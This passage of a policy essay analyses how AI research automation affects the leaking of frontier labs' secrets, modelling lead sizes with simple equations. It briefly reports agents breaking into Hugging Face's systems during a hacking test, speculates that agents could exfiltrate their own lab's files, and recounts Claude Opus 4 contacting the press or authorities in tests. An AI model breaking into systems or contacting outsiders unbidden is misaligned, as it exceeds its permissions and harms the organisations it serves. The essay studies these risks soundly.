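Forethought found it hard to say whether merging Western AI projects would make theft more or less likely. Some weak points, such as people and buildings, increase with the size of a project, while others increase with the number of projects. A more valuable target would also attract more determined attackers. Both considerations apply to an automated lab, which would have fewer researchers to bribe but something more valuable to steal. It would still need people to run its computers, so system administrators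 might become the people most worth bribing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists about 38 ways to attack a lab, including bribing its staff and getting an agent hired.

The AI workers could themselves be a risk. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), mentions that a group of agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. These agents were not selling secrets, but agents that can break into another company's systems could probably also get files out of their own lab, either because an outsider had tricked them or because they had picked up goals that nobody intended.

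Stolen files at least leave evidence, unlike knowledge a researcher carries in memory. A lab that could show a competitor had copied its logs would have a much better case than xAI had against OpenAI. The risk of such a lawsuit would deter an American company more than a foreign intelligence service.

#### Rented researchers

If a lab's model has learned to choose good experiments and the lab offers it to the public, a rival can also buy some of the judgement it would once have had to hire researchers for. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones, but a company can use a coding agent for ordinary engineering and gain much of the benefit. This differs from distillation because the rival uses the model to do work and need not train on its answers.

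A rival would not catch up with the leading lab by renting automated researchers from it. Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so customers get an older model than the lab's own staff use. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that AI companies also use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their models as members of the public do. A rival such as Google could match that amount of compute, but a small start-up could not. A public model also has general skill but lacks the information in the leader's private notes, unless the lab has trained it on them.

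A lab could withhold its best model, and Toner and colleagues think faster research may widen the gap between what companies have and what the public can use. But labs need revenue to pay for chips. If the leader stopped selling its best model while a rival kept selling its own, customers would move to the rival, and their spending would help it catch up. Withholding is therefore easiest for a lab that is already far ahead or has another source of money, as Google does.

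#### Small labs with AI staff

Automation could also make it easier for researchers to leave. Thinking Machines had trouble because larger companies kept hiring its people. A founder who can replace most of a team with AI has fewer people to lose. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, founded Core Automation in 2026, and former Anthropic researchers founded Mirendil. Both labs intend to have AI do much of the research that would otherwise need a large staff. The Next Web describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 100,000.

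If that is right, three people leaving a frontier lab could be as serious a threat as thirty were before. They would still need compute, perhaps more than before. A lab with 100 human researchers pays mainly for salaries and experiments, but one that wants the output of 100,000 has to pay for the AI workers as well as the experiments they propose. Founders would also depend on someone else's model, usually a released one weaker than what the leading labs use themselves. AI staff can solve the problem that broke up Thinking Machines without solving the chip shortage that has held back most other spin-offs.

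#### Outsiders who have to be let in

As fewer employees understand the research, governments and the public have more reason to want outsiders to examine it. For example, during METR's visit, Anthropic let it interview staff and showed it figures on training methods and compute use, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to Mowshowitz. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

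Anthropic evidently believes that some of its secrets would help a rival even if an evaluator only summarised them briefly. It may be overcautious, since a company loses little by redacting too much. But if it is right, a few pages of results would be very useful to a rival, and METR's staff now remember what was in them. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Those evaluators will be few and have good reason to be careful, since a single leak could end their access. Even so, with evaluators inside a lab, the number of people who know its secrets would fall less than the number of its research staff.

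### While people still direct the work

The leak is probably as large now as it has ever been. Labs still need thousands of people, nearly all of whom use AI to do more. A recruit who remembers an unpublished method no longer needs a team of engineers to rebuild it, because agents can write the code and run the first tests. One successful researcher at the CSET workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes work that would have taken him hours.

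On the other hand, what recruits know goes out of date sooner. Let $h$ be the time it takes to hire someone, including any notice period or garden leave, and $a$ the time the new lab needs to turn their knowledge into a working method. If progress is $g$ times as fast as today, then by the time the method works, the knowledge behind it is

$$g\,(h+a)$$

months old, counted in months of progress at today's pace. With a hiring time of three months and six more to apply the knowledge, the figure today is nine. Suppose AI doubles the pace and halves the time needed to apply the knowledge. The figure becomes $2 \times (3+3)$, or 12. If AI made both ten times as fast, it would be $10 \times (3+0.6)$, or 36.

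AI can shorten the time it takes to apply an idea but does much less to shorten a notice period, so hiring becomes a relatively slower way to catch up as research speeds up. Rivals can learn what the leader knows immediately from a remark at a party, or within hours or days by renting a model or stealing a file. They would come to rely more on these faster methods and less on hiring even before AI replaces human researchers.

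### When only a few directors remain

Suppose next that AI does most of the work and a few dozen people choose the goals. Aschenbrenner's plan of guarding only the details of a breakthrough would work less well if rivals also had AI researchers. Automated staff are best at well-defined tasks such as working out those details, so a director who reveals only that a certain approach succeeded may have given away most of what a rival needs.

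The history of reasoning models gives this some support. Once OpenAI had shown that the idea worked, DeepSeek needed only 130 days to pass o1-mini. Automated staff would speed up much of that work, although the training runs would still take time.

A lab could respond by telling even its directors less, but they can't choose well between projects without knowing how earlier ones went. As long as people make the main decisions, they have to know the most valuable facts, so the leak would probably narrow at this stage but not end. Years might pass with no important departure, and then one person could take much of the lab's strategy to a rival or to investors.

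### If AI did all of it

With full automation, AI would also choose the research direction, while people would supply the chips and set broad goals. A departing employee might then know little more than a well-informed customer. The view that automation would end the leak is most convincing in this case, at least for leaks through people.

Once research is automated, rivals might not need a leak to learn what the leader knows. Automated researchers at different labs would have learned from much of the same public writing, and might try similar ideas in a similar order. If so, labs would make the same discoveries independently even more often than human researchers do now, and secrecy would help the leader little. But a leader that automated its research first, or had more chips to run it on, could still pull away, even from rivals that knew everything it had known when its automated research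 began.

Experts disagree about whether progress would speed up so much. Participants in the CSET workshop who had strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levelled off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question, because the two groups make different assumptions about how research works. Toner and colleagues still report broad agreement that an extreme acceleration is possible. They warn that it could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the company's systems began to act in the outside world.

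Something milder may already have happened at Anthropic, which has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed that threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. Without METR's access, outsiders would have had only the company's account.

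### What researchers can refuse to do

A lab that no longer needed researchers would also lose people who can object to what it does. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, which would make many of them easier to replace. The letter had 1,386 signatures by September, according to the Korean forum post.

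Some researchers have influenced their employers. Curi reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another \$25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed at the company endorsed his concerns.

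These researchers have influence because they are hard to replace and could work for a competitor. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the people making them can leave. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. A lab that ended the leak by replacing its researchers with automated ones would therefore also weaken their influence.

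This check is easy to overstate. Curi also reported that executives had been responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents, so they might have changed course anyway. OpenAI fired three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which suggests there are limits to what it will accept. Researchers also don't always use their influence to restrain a lab. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, whose purpose was to oversee the company, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days.

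With automated staff, that threat would have been empty and the board might have won. Replacing researchers therefore gives more power to whoever has legal or physical control of the lab, whether that is its chief executive, its board or a government. Whether this makes the lab safer depends on who controls it. Either way, fewer people would be able to notice a problem. Toner and colleagues point out that companies would find it harder to identify and prevent harms if their researchers were less involved in the work.

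AI workers might sometimes object too. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes reported apparent fraud by a fictional employer to the authorities or the press when it had email access and instructions to act boldly. But a lab can train its models not to do this, and even a lab with nothing to hide would have a commercial reason to do so, because an AI worker that contacted outsiders would itself be a leak.

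### Signs that the leak is ending or moving

Anthropic's three published measures cover how much research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. None covers how many people know the company's main secrets. A lab that restricts access to its best methods could publish that number without revealing the methods. The number would help distinguish the two cases, as would several things outsiders can already partly observe.

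| What to observe | If the leak is ending | If the leak is moving |
|---|---|---|
| People who know each major new method | Fewer each year, including evaluators and security staff | Fewer researchers, but more outsiders and administrators |
| Pay offers from rivals | Lower for nearly all researchers | Much higher for a few research leaders |
| Thefts of weights or research logs | Rare, even as their value rises | More frequent or more serious |
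| New labs with a few dozen people | Far behind the frontier | Close to it within a year or two |
| Rivals' progress when the leader withholds its best model | Slower | Little changed |

Some of these signs could mislead. Offers might fall because investors had lost interest in AI, and rivals might slow down for lack of chips. Small labs might succeed through new discoveries rather than anything leaked from their founders' old employers. Successful thefts are the hardest to count, because a careful thief leaves no trace and a lab that discovers a theft may not announce it.

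The most useful evidence would be an assessment like METR's at a second lab, preferably one that trails Anthropic and uses models anyone can rent. If that lab had also doubled its pace, with most of the gain due to AI, automation would be spreading about as quickly as researchers' knowledge does now. If its pace had barely changed, Anthropic's private models and records would probably be giving the company an advantage that rivals can't get by hiring researchers or renting models.

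## How much a slower leak would add to a lead

If automation or better security slowed the leak from a leading lab, the lab's lead would grow, but not by much unless the period of fast progress lasted for years. This reasoning starts from an argument for long leads that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made in 2019 and then withdrew.

### Why a leader might pull away

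People who expected AI to develop gradually usually also expected no single project to get far ahead, since rivals would buy, copy or steal each new technique. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that AI would develop gradually but argued that one project could still get far ahead. He used the AI researcher Paul Christiano's description of a soft takeoff as a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that such a takeoff would give one project a decisive strategic advantage.

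Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If technology moved 10 to 100 times as fast, a decisive lead would shrink from 30 years to somewhere between three years and about four months. He thought leads of that size were fairly common between technology projects. (He also wrote that he was no historian.)

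To explain how one project could get that far ahead, he imagined projects that make discoveries and choose whether to publish them. Every project can use all the public discoveries plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private discoveries is ahead. A leader therefore has to make private discoveries faster than its closest rival, but not faster than everyone else combined.

Leaks could shrink a lead, but Kokotajlo didn't expect them to speed up 10 or 100 times along with research, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project does.

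In Kokotajlo's hypothetical example, the leading project starts a year ahead and loses half of that lead to spying, leaks and sales. He equated the remaining six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the pace of that period, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower end is well short of the 30 years he considered decisive.

### The retraction

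Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake within a few months and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which he had published by January 2021. He had confused a lead measured in private ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone starts making discoveries ten times as fast, a stock of ideas that would have taken rivals three years to match takes them less than four months.

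He compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up as they join a highway. If one starts three seconds ahead, the distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. This represents projects that keep all their ideas private. If the leading project instead makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The first car still gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

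Suppose a project is three years ahead when everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, and nothing leaks. Its lead immediately falls to 0.3 years. Each year, the project then makes ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. Ten percent of that progress is private, which adds 0.1 years to its lead at the new pace, so regaining a three-year lead would take 27 years.

Kokotajlo thought a company might still gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. That depends a great deal on the pace. If the company kept all of its research private, the same calculation gives nine years at 10 times the old pace. At 100 times the old pace, it gives less than one year, because a lead of 0.3 years would be enough.

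When a commenter suggested that leaks and spying would speed up less than technological progress, Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure it would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely in the AI transition than in earlier ones. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might take control of a government instead of fighting it.

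### Putting both effects together

A simple model can combine the slow leaks of the original argument with the shrinking lead of the retraction. It is only an illustration, and all its values are invented. Let $G$ be the leader's private knowledge, measured in years of progress at today's pace. Let $r$ be the speed of its research, with today's speed as 1, and $h$ the share of its discoveries that rivals neither receive nor find for themselves. The leak rate is $\lambda$. Then

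$$\frac{dG}{dt} = hr - \lambda G$$

The first term is the private knowledge the leader adds each year, and the second is what leaks out. The leak grows in proportion to $G$, so $G$ settles where the two terms are equal, at $hr/\lambda$. Rivals working at the same speed would need $h/\lambda$ years to make that much progress. That time does not depend on the speed $r$, so making everyone's research faster does not change the eventual lead, measured in years.

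Suppose $h$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 2, so half of any stock of secrets would leak in about four months. At today's speed, $G$ settles at 0.25, a lead of three months. That is longer than the median time a model has spent in first place since GPT-4 but shorter than the average Chinese lag.

If $r$ then jumps to 10 for everyone, rivals could cover the same three months of knowledge in nine days, which is the shrinking of the lead that Kokotajlo had missed. But the leader now adds five years' worth of private knowledge each year while the leak rate is still 2, so the lead starts to recover. The table also shows two other cases. In one, departures had caused half the leak and stop at the moment of the jump, which reduces $\lambda$ to 1. In the other, nothing leaks.

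| Leak rate | $G$ after half a year | Lead in time at the new speed | $G$ after three years | Lead in time at the new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.0 months | 2.49 | 3.0 months |
| 1 (departures stop) | 2.12 | 2.5 months | 4.76 | 5.7 months |
| 0 (no leak) | 2.75 | 3.3 months | 15.25 | 18.3 months |

Stopping departures would add 0.45 years of progress to the lead after half a year. At 14 points a year, that is about 6 points on the capabilities index, roughly GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over released rivals in April 2026. Rivals could gain those 6 points in 16 days at the new speed. After three years, stopping departures would nearly double the lead.

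So stopping departures matters more in a long takeoff than in a short one. In the first months after research speeds up, most of the leader's private knowledge is new and has had little time to leak, whatever the leak rate. If we ignore the small lead at the start, halving the leak rate from 2 to 1 multiplies the lead after $t$ years by

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A slower leak would increase the lead by 4 percent after one month, 24 percent after six months and 64 percent after 18 months. The gain would approach 100 percent only after several years.

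### If only the leader speeds up

The jump might also happen at only one lab. At today's speed, rivals match half of what the leader discovers, or half a year's progress each year. If they continue at that rate while the leader makes ten years' progress a year, they match only 5 percent of its discoveries, so $h$ rises to 0.95. After half a year, $G$ would be 3.1 with a leak rate of 2 and 3.9 with a leak rate of 1.

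In those six months, being the only lab to speed up adds about 1.4 years to $G$, three times as much as stopping departures when everyone speeds up. After three years, the two add about the same amount. So in a short takeoff, a lab would gain more by automating its research before its rivals than by keeping its staff.

The length of past leads depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $\lambda$, so it does not show how much a slower leak would add. A lab that keeps a quarter of its discoveries from rivals and has a leak rate of 1 would also have a lead of three months. If everyone's research became ten times as fast, halving that lab's leak rate would increase its lead by 15 percent after half a year, compared with 27 percent in the table. Only direct measurements of leaks could show which case is closer to the truth.

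### A published model with the same form

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses an equation of the same form for two countries. Gan assumes that a follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month by learning from the leader. That is a leak rate of about 1.3 a year, between the invented values of 1 and 2.

Gan chose this rate so that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the result is sensitive to them. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the follower gets 94 percent of its progress from the leader if it is four months behind, 80 percent if it is six months behind, and 58 percent if it is eight months behind.

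A follower needs longer than the original lead to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes, until it has only its own research. When Gan halved the rate of learning from the leader, the follower needed 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. With its own research slowed by a quarter, the follower needed 13.5 months. A slower leak could therefore give a lab more time to pause for safety work, but well under twice as much, because its rivals would still be doing their own research.

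### What the simple model leaves out

The model leaves out compute, so a leaked secret counts as equally useful to every rival, although many lack the compute to use it. In the scenario behind AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China steals American algorithmic secrets and model weights but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less compute. A scenario is not evidence, but if compute matters that much, leaks narrow a gap less than the model implies, and stopping them would add less to a lead.

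The model also holds research speed constant, although a lab with better AI can do faster research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that once AI has automated research, the amount of research labour is proportional to the quality of the software, with compute held constant. To put a simple version of this into the model, suppose each year of private knowledge makes the leader faster than its rivals by a fraction $k$. Then

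$$\frac{dG}{dt} = hr + (kr-\lambda)G$$

The lead still settles if $kr$ is less than $\lambda$, but grows faster and faster if $kr$ is greater. With $k$ at 0.15 and everyone's basic speed at 10, $kr$ is 1.5, so the lead settles at a leak rate of 2 but not at a leak rate of 1. After half a year, the lead is 2.4 years of progress at the faster leak rate and 3.2 at the slower one. After three years, the leads are 7.8 and 35.9. At today's speed, $kr$ would be only 0.15, so a leak rate that has kept the labs close together until now could fail to do so once research accelerates.

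The leak rate could affect how fast labs choose to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) describes three labs that race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have agreed on, taking 69 months. A slower leak might therefore encourage labs to race harder, which would leave less time for it to add to a lead.

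### Leads that fade and leads that compound

The same split between leads that settle and leads that run away appears in a much larger model by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated two competing economies that both have AI able to replace human labour. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that feeds on itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in time by any policy open to it. His equation for the technology gap $x$ is

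$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \phi + \ell x + \beta z$$

Here $\phi$ is a temporary head start, $z$ is the gap in how widely the two economies use AI, and $\beta$ is how much they learn from using it. Sytsma writes $\lambda_x$ for $\ell$. When $\ell$ is negative, it shrinks the gap, like a leak. When it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than knowledge can spread. Two more equations describe the use of AI and the hardware it runs on, which the leader can expand with its extra income.

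Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. About 21 percent ended in convergence, with the early lead fading. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in the remaining 28 percent the gap was growing more slowly.

Sytsma drew $\ell$ evenly from between -0.30 and 0.50, so in about 62 percent of the simulations a technology lead reinforced itself by assumption, and in this model any such lead diverges. These runs also made up 96 percent of those that reached a hundredfold income gap. The results therefore don't show that early leads have a four in five chance of compounding, and Sytsma says they are not a forecast.

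The range for $\ell$ also covers only leaks much slower than those between AI labs. Even at the range's limit of -0.30, half of a technology gap would take more than two years to close, compared with six or seven months at Gan's rate. Sytsma based that limit on how quickly the value of past research declines, which is reasonable for whole economies but a poor guide to labs whose employees can join a competitor across town.

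Leaks also affect the upper limit. Sytsma got 0.50 by assuming that automation would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the technology's quality, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive copying and the spread of knowledge. If better secrecy preserved half of that extra speed, the limit would double to about 1.

When Sytsma increased the head start from 3 months to 24 in economies where investment adjusts quickly, the share of leads that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 to 62 percent, but the share that faded stayed at about a fifth. The longer head start made runaway leads larger but did not turn fading leads into runaway ones. Slowing the leak could turn fading leads into runaway ones, because it changes $\ell$. It would also have time to take effect, since self-reinforcing leads took about ten years on average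 to reach a hundredfold gap.

Both Sytsma's model and the simple one assume that the leak rate stays constant as a lead grows. On the turnover view, the rate should rise, because rivals offer more for the leader's staff the further behind they fall. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when the gap was wider, a runaway lead would level off at some very large size. Suppose that in the simple model the leak grows with the square of $G$, and the lead again starts at three months. If everyone's research became ten times as fast, $G$ would settle at 0.79 instead of 2.5, and rivals could cover that in about four weeks. Halving the leak would then lengthen the lead by only 41 percent, however long the takeoff lasted.
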